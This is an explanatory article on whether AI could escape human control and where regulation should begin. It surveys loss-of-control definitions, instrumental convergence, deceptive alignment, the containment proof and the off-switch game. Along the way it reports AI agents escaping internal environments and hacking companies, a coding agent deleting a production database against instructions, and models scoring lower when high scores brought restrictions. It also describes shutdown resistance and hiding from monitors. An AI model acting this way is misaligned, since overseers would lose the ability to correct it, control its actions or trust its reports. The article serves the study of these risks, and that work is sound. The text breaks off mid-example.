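# Whether AI can become too capable for humans to control, and when regulation should begin

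## The basic concepts of control and regulation thresholds

AI control is the ability of people to direct, correct and stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about whether a system could become too capable for people to control, whether current chatbots are anywhere near that point, and what should trigger regulation. Lawmakers have to choose a trigger before anyone has firm answers to the first two questions.

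The concern that humans could lose control of machines is nearly as old as the computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing raised it in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent machinery: A heretical theory", which the House of Lords Library cites in its briefing for a January 2026 parliamentary debate. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 of machines that act too fast for their operators to step in. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good wrote about what researchers now call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little human involvement.

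### Control, oversight and capability

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts four kinds of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which differ in how much they leave to the machine. Suppose a person tells a system to clear out old files. Under explicit control, the system follows the order literally and deletes every old file, including those the computer needs to run. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and keeps the files the computer needs. Under intention-based control, it also works out which documents the person would miss and keeps those. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and deletes whatever it estimates the person would want gone. A system that interprets more does less harm by taking orders literally, but it is harder to predict. The paper defines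 loss of control as the point where implicit or intention-based control fails and developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does.

Oversight means watching and judging what an AI system does. Control usually depends on oversight, but a person can watch a system closely and have no means of stopping it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes control as acting before or during a system's operation to prevent a failure, while oversight mostly detects failures, often afterwards, and leads to repairs or better rules. An alarm that flags odd behaviour is oversight, and it prevents harm only if somebody can then intervene. A car's fuel injector runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control it by fixing its limits in advance. This works because they can describe every situation the injector will meet, which nobody can do for a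 system that takes on any task in any setting.

A system's capabilities are what it can do under favourable conditions, even if it never does so in ordinary use. A system is aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend. Alignment would be enough for control, as Uuk and colleagues point out, but it is not necessary, since good enough safeguards might keep a misaligned system under control.

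### What counts as losing control

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to write, similarly describes one or more general-purpose systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats those two cases separately, because when nobody can reverse an incident, only preparations made beforehand can help, such as limiting what an AI system could attack.

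*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, instead defines loss of control by its consequences. Under this definition, loss of control occurs when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The definition applies whether or not people can recover.

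Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that such definitions, including RAND's, never establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things: the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole. People can lose control over things they care about, such as a food supply, through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control of anything. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause such losses, and that this potential has long existed.

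The definitions give different results for a real case, in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This was not a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people regained control easily. It is doubtful that it was one under RAND's, since oversight failed but nothing catastrophic followed. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the company did lose control, temporarily and at one level. Their definition is good for tracing how people lose control, but it would make a poor legal trigger because so many ordinary failures satisfy it.

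In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which also discusses the database case, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose a graded scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They rated each for severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using economic cost as a proxy for both. The score is 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion), so every tenfold rise in cost adds about 6.8 points.

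| Grade | What it covers | Boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion, or 62 points | An agent buys goods after a request only to find the cheapest option |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between the other two grades | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow |
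| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell into the bounded grade, four into the strict grade and none below, so Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control, though they allow that some may be early warnings of it. Because the scale derives both ratings from one cost estimate, it cannot identify a system that does little damage but that nobody can shut down, which is arguably the purest case of lost control.

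### Capability, behaviour and surroundings

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold for an AI system to escape human control, so high capability alone is not enough. The system must have capabilities that could undermine control, such as hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans, or copying itself to new hardware. It must tend to use those capabilities to undermine control. And people must have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the opportunity to do harm. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access, and what it has permission to do.

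The harmful tendency can come from a person who builds or instructs a system to resist control, or it can arise by accident during training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that nobody intended, though its behavior looked correct throughout training.

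Losing control requires all the conditions at once, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. Someone can therefore expect extremely capable systems and still think the danger is small. But one condition can make another more likely. Stix and colleagues point out that a highly advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more permissions, so its capability would help create the surroundings needed for a loss of control. They add that a malfunction could trigger a loss of control without any misaligned goal.

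People also dispute which condition to blame. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system that summer, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reply that the panel mistakes a failure of corporate and environmental oversight for a failure of alignment. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because the panel itself gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The dispute still matters for regulation, since the panel's diagnosis points to rules about how companies train models, while its critics'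 diagnosis points to rules about security and liability.

All of this concerns active loss of control, in which the system itself undermines control. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. The House of Lords Library attributes this to decisions that are too fast, complex or opaque to follow, competitive pressure to automate, and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much. Passive loss of control can happen even if the system is unable to escape and has no tendency to resist, so testing the model alone could reveal no problem while an organisation was losing control of its affairs.

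### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot is a general-purpose model that people use through conversation, with a person reading each reply. An agent is a general-purpose model with tools and permission to take many steps on its own, such as running code or making payments. The same model can be used as either. Mollick (2026) writes in *Agency and Agents* that for much of the last few years, AI sat in a chat window until someone asked it for something.

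People have less opportunity to check an AI agent's work than a chatbot's. A chatbot's bad answer usually does nothing until a reader acts on it, so the reader has a chance to catch the mistake. An agent's step takes effect at once. Reviewing a thousand steps for thirty seconds each would take a person more than eight hours, and the person might still not understand what the steps would do. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software. Programmers can test these changes, but watching them in real time is of little use, because often even the software's developers do not understand what a change will affect. An agent can also take actions that a customer-service chatbot cannot. With access to cloud computing, it could set up new computing resources or copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

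The usual remedy is a human in the loop, a person who approves each action before it happens. Manheim and Homewood warn that this approval can become a formality when nobody has designed the system around the person's judgement. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 14 practitioners, also found a small-scale form of passive loss of control: operators review outputs less critically as agents prove useful, and gradually give up authority they never meant to transfer. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) argues against developing agents that can write and run their own code beyond preset constraints, but accepts semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

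A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Internal deployment is a developer's use of such a model inside the company, which can begin before public release and often continues afterward. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Mollick notes that companies use versions without the consumer product's guardrails for security tests. Reassurance about current chatbots therefore does not apply to every system their makers run, and a law whose duties start at public release would not cover these agents.

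### Where legal duties should begin

The word "threshold" can refer to three levels. The failure level is where humans would lose control. The warning level is where tests or incidents show that a system is gaining the means to undermine control. The legal threshold is where duties begin, such as testing, reporting or limits on use. Lawmakers can base it on measures such as training compute, capability or risk. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (10^25 FLOP is ten million billion billion operations). A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, and a risk threshold is a level of estimated probability and severity of harm that a developer may not exceed.

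Lawmakers normally set the legal threshold below the failure level, because duties to test and correct a system help little once it is out of control. They also have to leave a margin, since nobody knows where the failure level lies. According to Somani and colleagues, there is no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. Testing capabilities separately may miss the effects of combining them, and in some experiments models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would bring restrictions. Safeguards are also uncertain. The UN panel's preliminary report, which the news outlet Rudaw covered, found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

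The delay between measuring a model's capabilities and responding to them widens the margin further. The assessment published by Uuk and colleagues in October 2026 covers systems available up to mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would grow eightfold if 21 months passed between a measurement and an effective response. Crossing a legal threshold therefore means only that someone has to start examining the model or take precautions, not that the model has been found uncontrollable.

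A threshold that is too low imposes costs on developers whose systems could not undermine control. It can also lock in ineffective rules and divert regulators from risks with stronger evidence. False alarms may lead the public to dismiss real warnings. If the threshold is too high, it allows harm to occur before developers' duties take effect, and that harm may be irreversible.

A simple calculation shows how the two errors trade off. Let *p* be the chance that a system at some level causes a loss of control, *H* the harm, *r* the share of the risk that the duties remove, and *C* their cost. The duties are worth having when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, so *p* has to exceed *C* / (*r* × *H*). Duties that cost $10 million and halve the risk of a $1.4 billion disaster are worth having once *p* passes about 1.4 percent. If the disaster is a hundred times worse, the threshold falls to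 about 0.014 percent. This low threshold is the case for starting early, but the case weakens if the duties do little. If they remove a twentieth of the risk of the $1.4 billion disaster instead of half, the threshold rises to about 14 percent.

Nobody can yet measure *p* or *r* well, but lawmakers can set different levels for different duties. They can require reports at a low level, where a mistake does little harm, and ban deployment only at a higher one. Such rules, which policy writers call if-then commitments, state in advance which action each condition requires.

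## The argument that capability can defeat control

According to the best-known argument for loss of control, enough capability would also give an AI the other two conditions for escape, a tendency to resist control and the opportunity to do so. Different writers contributed steps of this argument over about sixty years.

1. An AI system may pursue goals that its makers did not intend. Norbert Wiener made this point in 1960, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later built a book around it.
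2. For most goals, staying in operation and gaining resources help. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence.
3. A system that plans better than its overseers can defeat their attempts to correct it. Wiener reached a version of this from speed alone, and Roman Yampolskiy defends the strongest version.
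4. AI systems can come to plan that much better than people. I. J. Good gave the classic reason, which he called an intelligence explosion.

The conclusion is that once a system is sufficiently more capable than people, they keep control of it only if its goals happen to allow it. The first premise is only that a system *may* have unintended goals, so the argument shows that control could fail, but not how likely that is.

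### Goals that nobody intended

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants a wish exactly as worded. A bottle factory set to maximum production could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned to stop it. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points and sacrifice the country if the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted. Wiener wrote that people who cannot interrupt a machine had better be certain they have given it the goal they truly want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

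In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell blames the problem of control on the standard way of building AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine optimises it. The machine may sacrifice anything they forget to include. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, making a system more intelligent would not by itself correct a bad goal.

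The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such a system would ever be in a position to do great harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has done well at less critical work, so a system that took instructions too literally would fail before it was given that work.

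This is a good answer to Wiener's folk tales, and the chatbots of 2026 usually understand what a request means. But a system can understand a goal without pursuing it. The agent that learned to go to a coin's old position, rather than to the coin, passed every test in training. A system could also behave well during testing because it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem, and point out that testers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deceit.

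Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that research could show the risk to be zero. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but more measurement could settle whether it would hit. Research on misalignment could also show that the danger is real, so calling the risk speculative is a reason to do the research rather than to expect good news. Researchers also disagree about how relevant it is that today's AI systems mostly seem nice. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, names this as one crux of the disagreement between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil.

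### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Being turned off would stop it from playing, so almost any action that prevents this is worth taking by the standard of that goal. Russell makes the same point by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The chess robot also has a reason to acquire computing power, money and energy, even at other people's expense, because they would help it play better. It has a reason to protect its goal from changes too, since a future version with a different goal would play less chess. The robot would have these reasons even if nobody programmed them in and it had no fear of death.

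The argument assumes that the system behaves like a rational agent with consistent preferences. Omohundro supported this with a theorem from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending money for nothing, and others can exploit it. An agent without such weaknesses acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some fixed measure of outcomes. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove their own inconsistencies and so approach this ideal. Mathematicians have since proved versions of the resource claim for idealised agents, but experiments are needed to find out whether a trained language model resembles such an agent.

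Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known critic of this step. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, animals evolved a survival instinct because those without one left fewer descendants, but engineers have no need to build one into a machine. This doesn't answer Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot has no survival instinct either and protects itself only as a means to playing chess.

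LeCun's better objection is that designers would give a machine safeguards as well as a goal, and could correct it when it misbehaved. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) defines the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so both men accept that designers can counteract them, but they disagree about how hard that is. Omohundro thought it very hard for a system able to change itself. If designers blocked access to its code, the system would try to get around the block. If they gave it an aversion to changing itself, it might build a second system to run the changed program. But the first case assumes that the safeguard is outside the system's goals, and the second assumes that designers forbid one method and leave the aim untouched. A system whose goals included letting its operators stop it would have no reason to try either workaround. Russell proposes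 something close to this, a machine that is uncertain what people want and therefore treats their attempt to switch it off as useful information.

LeCun's view has changed little since. In an October 2026 interview reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he dismissed the fear of extinction. He attributes the year's rogue agents to leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models, according to the summary of his view in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). A leak explains how an agent got out but not why it used the gap, which the argument about resources and access is meant to explain.

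The strength of the incentive depends on the system's goal and circumstances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states that resources or continued operation could become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints, but that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power. For example, a system with ten minutes and a fixed budget to translate a letter gains little from a second data centre.

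### Bounded services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with long-term goals. It could be a large collection of services, each with a limited task, a limited budget and an end point. For example, one service would propose designs for a bridge, another would test them, and people would choose among them. Some services would develop new services, so AI research could be largely automated. The collection as a whole could surpass people at every task without containing anything that plans to preserve itself.

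Drexler's point about what developers could build weakens the assumption that superhuman ability has to come with open-ended goals, but it is less useful for predicting what they will build. Customers who want a whole project done would rather not divide it into pieces and inspect each one, and companies now sell agents that take many steps on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wish to automate larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation" and accept that giving in to it makes systems harder to understand and control. They expect the resulting failures to act as a natural check.

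A group of AI services could also pursue a goal that none of them was built to pursue, for example if one writes a plan, another carries it out and a third checks the result. It therefore matters in practice whether people can get most of the value of AI from short, bounded tasks. The answer may be different for translating letters than for running a company.

### Outplanning the overseer

Wiener thought a machine could escape human control by being faster than people, even if it was no cleverer. He allowed that people may well be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has acted. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before stopping the car. Wiener compared the overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the brain gets no signal about where the legs are. Likewise, an overseer may have a working off switch but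 learn too late that it should be used.

Wiener pointed to programs that learned checkers and could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of training. He thought these programs were already no longer under their makers' fully effective control. He also saw a contradiction in wanting a servant to be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, and gave the example of educated Greek slaves, who must often have dominated their Roman masters.

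Yampolskiy takes this argument furthest. He argues that no arrangement between literal obedience and full delegation gives people both full control of a superintelligent system and its full benefits. In his view, those who say such a system can be controlled carry the burden of proof, and nobody has met it. It is fair to demand that proof from a company about to deploy such a system, but the lack of it doesn't prove that the system is dangerous, and engineers control many machines without a proof of safety.

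The checkers program outplayed its author but could not stop anyone from unplugging it, so skill at a task does not by itself defeat control. Narayanan and Kapoor generalise this point. They argue that the concern should be power, the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is a vague stand-in for it. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. On this view, loss of control takes two steps, in which growing capability first turns into power and that power is then used against people. Those who fear superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and try to prevent the second by aligning the system's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on the first step, trying to keep capable systems from acquiring power.

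Most of their methods come from older kinds of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop an operation that passes a preset limit, and designers can make actions reversible so that a late correction still works. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. To address the problem of speed, they cite nuclear reactors, where people run the plant and narrow automatic tools handle events that need a fast response. Like Manheim and Homewood, they expect that people asked to approve every step will end up approving without real review.

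They also expect overseers to use AI themselves, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. They admit that chess is an exception, since a human playing alongside a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. But they think few real tasks are like chess, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters most for control, because a system that could talk its overseers into anything would not need to defeat technical safeguards.

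*AI is Not Normal Technology* shares some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions but rejects the idea that controlling AI requires no technical breakthrough. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will come to cover the full range of human abilities, including managing other AI systems, in which case chess would no longer be the exception. In an interview summarised in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people very little chance of controlling it. He also thinks that no single current method has better than even odds of making such a system controllable.

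The comparison with AI-assisted people assumes that the assistant is trustworthy, but an overseer who cannot check the main system may be equally unable to check the assistant. Limits on access are more reliable because they do not depend on understanding the system's reasoning. However, they work only if the system cannot get around them. The agents that breached Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 gained access by breaking in, not through a record of reliable work, so capability turned into power at the step where Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop it. But the breach also supports their argument, because security had been neglected and ordinary precautions might have prevented it.

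The essay acknowledges some limits to its case, including that it leaves out military AI. It concedes that a company controlling almost every consumer device might bring down civilisation along with itself before the market punished its carelessness. It also assumes that organisations adopt AI slowly in consequential work, and says the speed of adoption is important to track.

Their emphasis has since shifted. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation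 that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They also called for society's resilience to become central to managing AI risks, with alignment as only one part. The core claim about institutions remains, but with a stated condition under which it would fail.

### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that whether the resulting "explosion" led to Utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) stated the argument in the form that has lasted. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines,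 those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes this condition, but shorter versions of the quotation, such as the one in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, leave it out. The omission matters because Good was already relying on the machine's cooperation to keep people in control.

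Self-improvement leads to an explosion only if the gains don't shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. If every generation of AI designs a successor that is 50 percent better, the tenth successor is about 58 times as good as the original. If the gain instead halves each time, from 50 percent to 25 to 12.5 and so on, no successor is ever 2.4 times as good as the original.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the second pattern is more plausible. Good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress also depends on its slowest part, so faster thinking does little for a project waiting for a factory or an experiment. And physical limits eventually stop any exponential trend.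 Thorstad concludes that the extraordinary claim of runaway growth needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

Believers in the intelligence explosion have two replies. The first is that AI could supply the extra researchers, since a developer with enough computers can run more copies of a model instead of hiring and training people, as chip companies had to. This reply is weaker against bottlenecks, because the copies also have to wait for experiments. The second is that Thorstad requires more growth than the argument about control needs. Runaway growth has to continue for a long time to produce the superintelligence Good described, but control fails as soon as systems outplan their overseers, and a short burst of progress might be enough for that.

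LeCun expects gradual progress too. At an October 2026 event in Seoul, he said that AI advances step by step in many fields, so no system with superpowers will suddenly appear and rule over people, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He thinks current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions are awkward for his argument because they are two of the skills AI research uses most.

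Evidence on whether AI can do that research by itself is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues see rapid progress on tasks where a computer can verify success, and a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he agrees with sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how productive they are.

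A gradual rise in AI capability would not by itself remove the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a capability-control gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where the first term is what AI systems can do at time *t* and the second is people's combined ability to understand, limit and interrupt them. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens, however slowly. They stress that the two terms have no common unit. The formula therefore cannot identify a danger point, and a widening gap may still leave a safe margin. Gradual progress does offer time, and probably some failures small enough to learn from.

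### Losing control without a hostile machine

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people leverage even where they had no vote. If AI took over the work, people would lose that leverage. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is true of some oil-rich states.

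Each handover of decisions to AI can be sensible for whoever makes it. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a firm with more money has more influence over the rules. Losses of human control in the economy, politics and culture can then reinforce one another without anybody choosing the result. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes a related claim from the essay *Control Inversion*, that AI systems will eventually absorb power from people rather than grant it to them.

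People who delegate work to AI can also lose the skill they need to oversee it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that AI drafted. The lawyer learned to notice missing clauses by drafting contracts, which the AI now does. Better systems make this worse, because people hand over more work and see fewer errors. In classic flight-simulator studies, pilots using an automated aid made errors about 55 percent of the time in situations where they had the information to catch its mistake.

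Those studies show overreliance while people are using the aid. Testing whether people also lose skill requires taking the aid away. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this with doctors in Poland who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced the tool and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may account for part of the fall. Anthropic, which publishes data on how people use its models, declines to predict that widespread loss of skill will follow.

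One objection to the larger argument is that people would still own the AI systems, vote and write the laws, and that honest AI advisers could help them notice when an institution no longer served them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising and instructing AI to become a growing share of human work, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. They accept part of the concern, since they consider concentration of power and democratic decline more important than the catastrophic risks, but they think such harms are unlikely to be existential. Organisations can also deliberately maintain people's skills. Pilots have to fly regularly without the autopilot, and the World Economic Forum article recommends similar practice for other professions, as well as rules requiring overseers to show they can override a system.

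Sienicki and Sienicki argue that to reach its strongest conclusion, the argument must show that consequential authority passes to AI, that people's real influence shrinks as a result, and that every realistic way of restoring that influence disappears. Evidence that people delegate decisions to AI establishes only the first condition. The last is the hardest to show because societies have reversed many arrangements that looked permanent, though they usually did so with the kinds of pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to vanish.

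### Which observations would settle the premises

Most of these claims are empirical. The main exception is the claim that resources help with most goals, which follows largely from what it means to have a goal. Whether trained systems act on that incentive is also an empirical question.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems acquire unintended goals | Models behave well in tests and differently when they detect no test, and more so as they improve | Goals hold in unfamiliar situations, and inspection of the model's internals agrees |
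| They seek resources and continued operation | Agents on ordinary tasks resist shutdown or take access nobody gave them | Agents accept shutdown and leave useful access alone, even when this costs them the task |
| Better planners defeat correction | Overseers with the best available tools catch less sabotage as the gap in ability widens | The share they catch stays steady as the gap widens |
| A large gap will open | Each generation of AI shortens the work on the next, including open-ended research | Far more AI labour produces no faster progress |
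| Delegation removes human control | Staff cannot do or judge the work without AI, and organisations cannot afford to withdraw it | People regularly overrule, replace or withdraw systems at a bearable cost |

Shutdown tests are more informative when an agent resists than when it complies. Resistance in an experiment shows that such behaviour is possible, but an agent that complies may be safe or may have recognised the experiment. The second explanation becomes harder to rule out as systems become more capable.

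## Mathematical results on containment and shutdown

Unlike a test, a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions. The best-known theorems about control address whether anyone can check in advance that a program is harmless and whether a capable machine would let people switch it off.

### The containment proof

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that strict containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their proof rests on the halting problem, which dates from 1936. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021.

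Some programs finish and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. Running a program won't always show which kind it is, because one that is still going after a year might finish the next day. Alan Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proved that no checker can correctly predict whether a program will finish for every program and input. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

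Alfonseca and colleagues show that predicting harm is at least as hard:

1. Suppose that some procedure always answers correctly, in finite time, whether a given program will harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T finishes, so it does harm exactly when T halts.
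4. Apply the procedure from step 1 to the new program. "Harmful" means that T halts, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.
5. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. That is impossible, so the procedure cannot exist.

The paper defines containment as stopping a program if it would harm people and letting it run otherwise, so containment requires a procedure that can decide whether a program would harm people. To apply the result to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that such a machine could run any program, with the state of the world as input.

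But an ordinary laptop can also run any program, if it has enough memory, and none of the five steps involves intelligence, so we can't use the theorem to identify a level of capability at which control fails. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use phone apps even though nobody can prove that opening one won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. They may be right to doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

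Even tiny programs can be hard to analyse. When the paper came out, experts believed that about 40 machines with only five internal states each would run forever, but they could not prove it. An online collaboration settled all of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out proving what a particular program does. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) likewise notes that some procedures can solve the halting problem for some inputs.

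People can also refuse to run any program they haven't proved safe. A checker that never marks a harmful program as safe can exist if it is allowed to answer "unknown". If operators run only the programs it marks as safe, they won't run any harmful ones. This approach fails the paper's definition of containment only because it also blocks some harmless programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this would exclude the systems people most want. Formal verification, which proves that software is correct, works on restricted kinds of program, such as the paper's example of train scheduling. A machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would need far broader inputs. This is a serious practical objection, although verification has advanced since 2016. Another difficulty is that the proof treats "harm humans" as a single labelled instruction. Real harm has no such label, so anyone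 trying to prove an AI system harmless would first have to define harm exactly.

### The off-switch game

Designers could try to give a machine a reason to let people stop it, instead of predicting what it will do. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, worked out when a machine would have such a reason. The game formalizes Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about what people want.

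A robot wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know how much the action it is considering is worth to that human. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

If the human never makes mistakes, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, because the human allows a good action and blocks a bad one. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better.

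A numerical example shows how much human error matters. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −20 otherwise, and the human misjudges it with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad. Acting at once is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) on average. Deferring is worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 20(1 − *p*)*e*, because a good action goes ahead only if the human judges correctly and a bad one only if the human errs.

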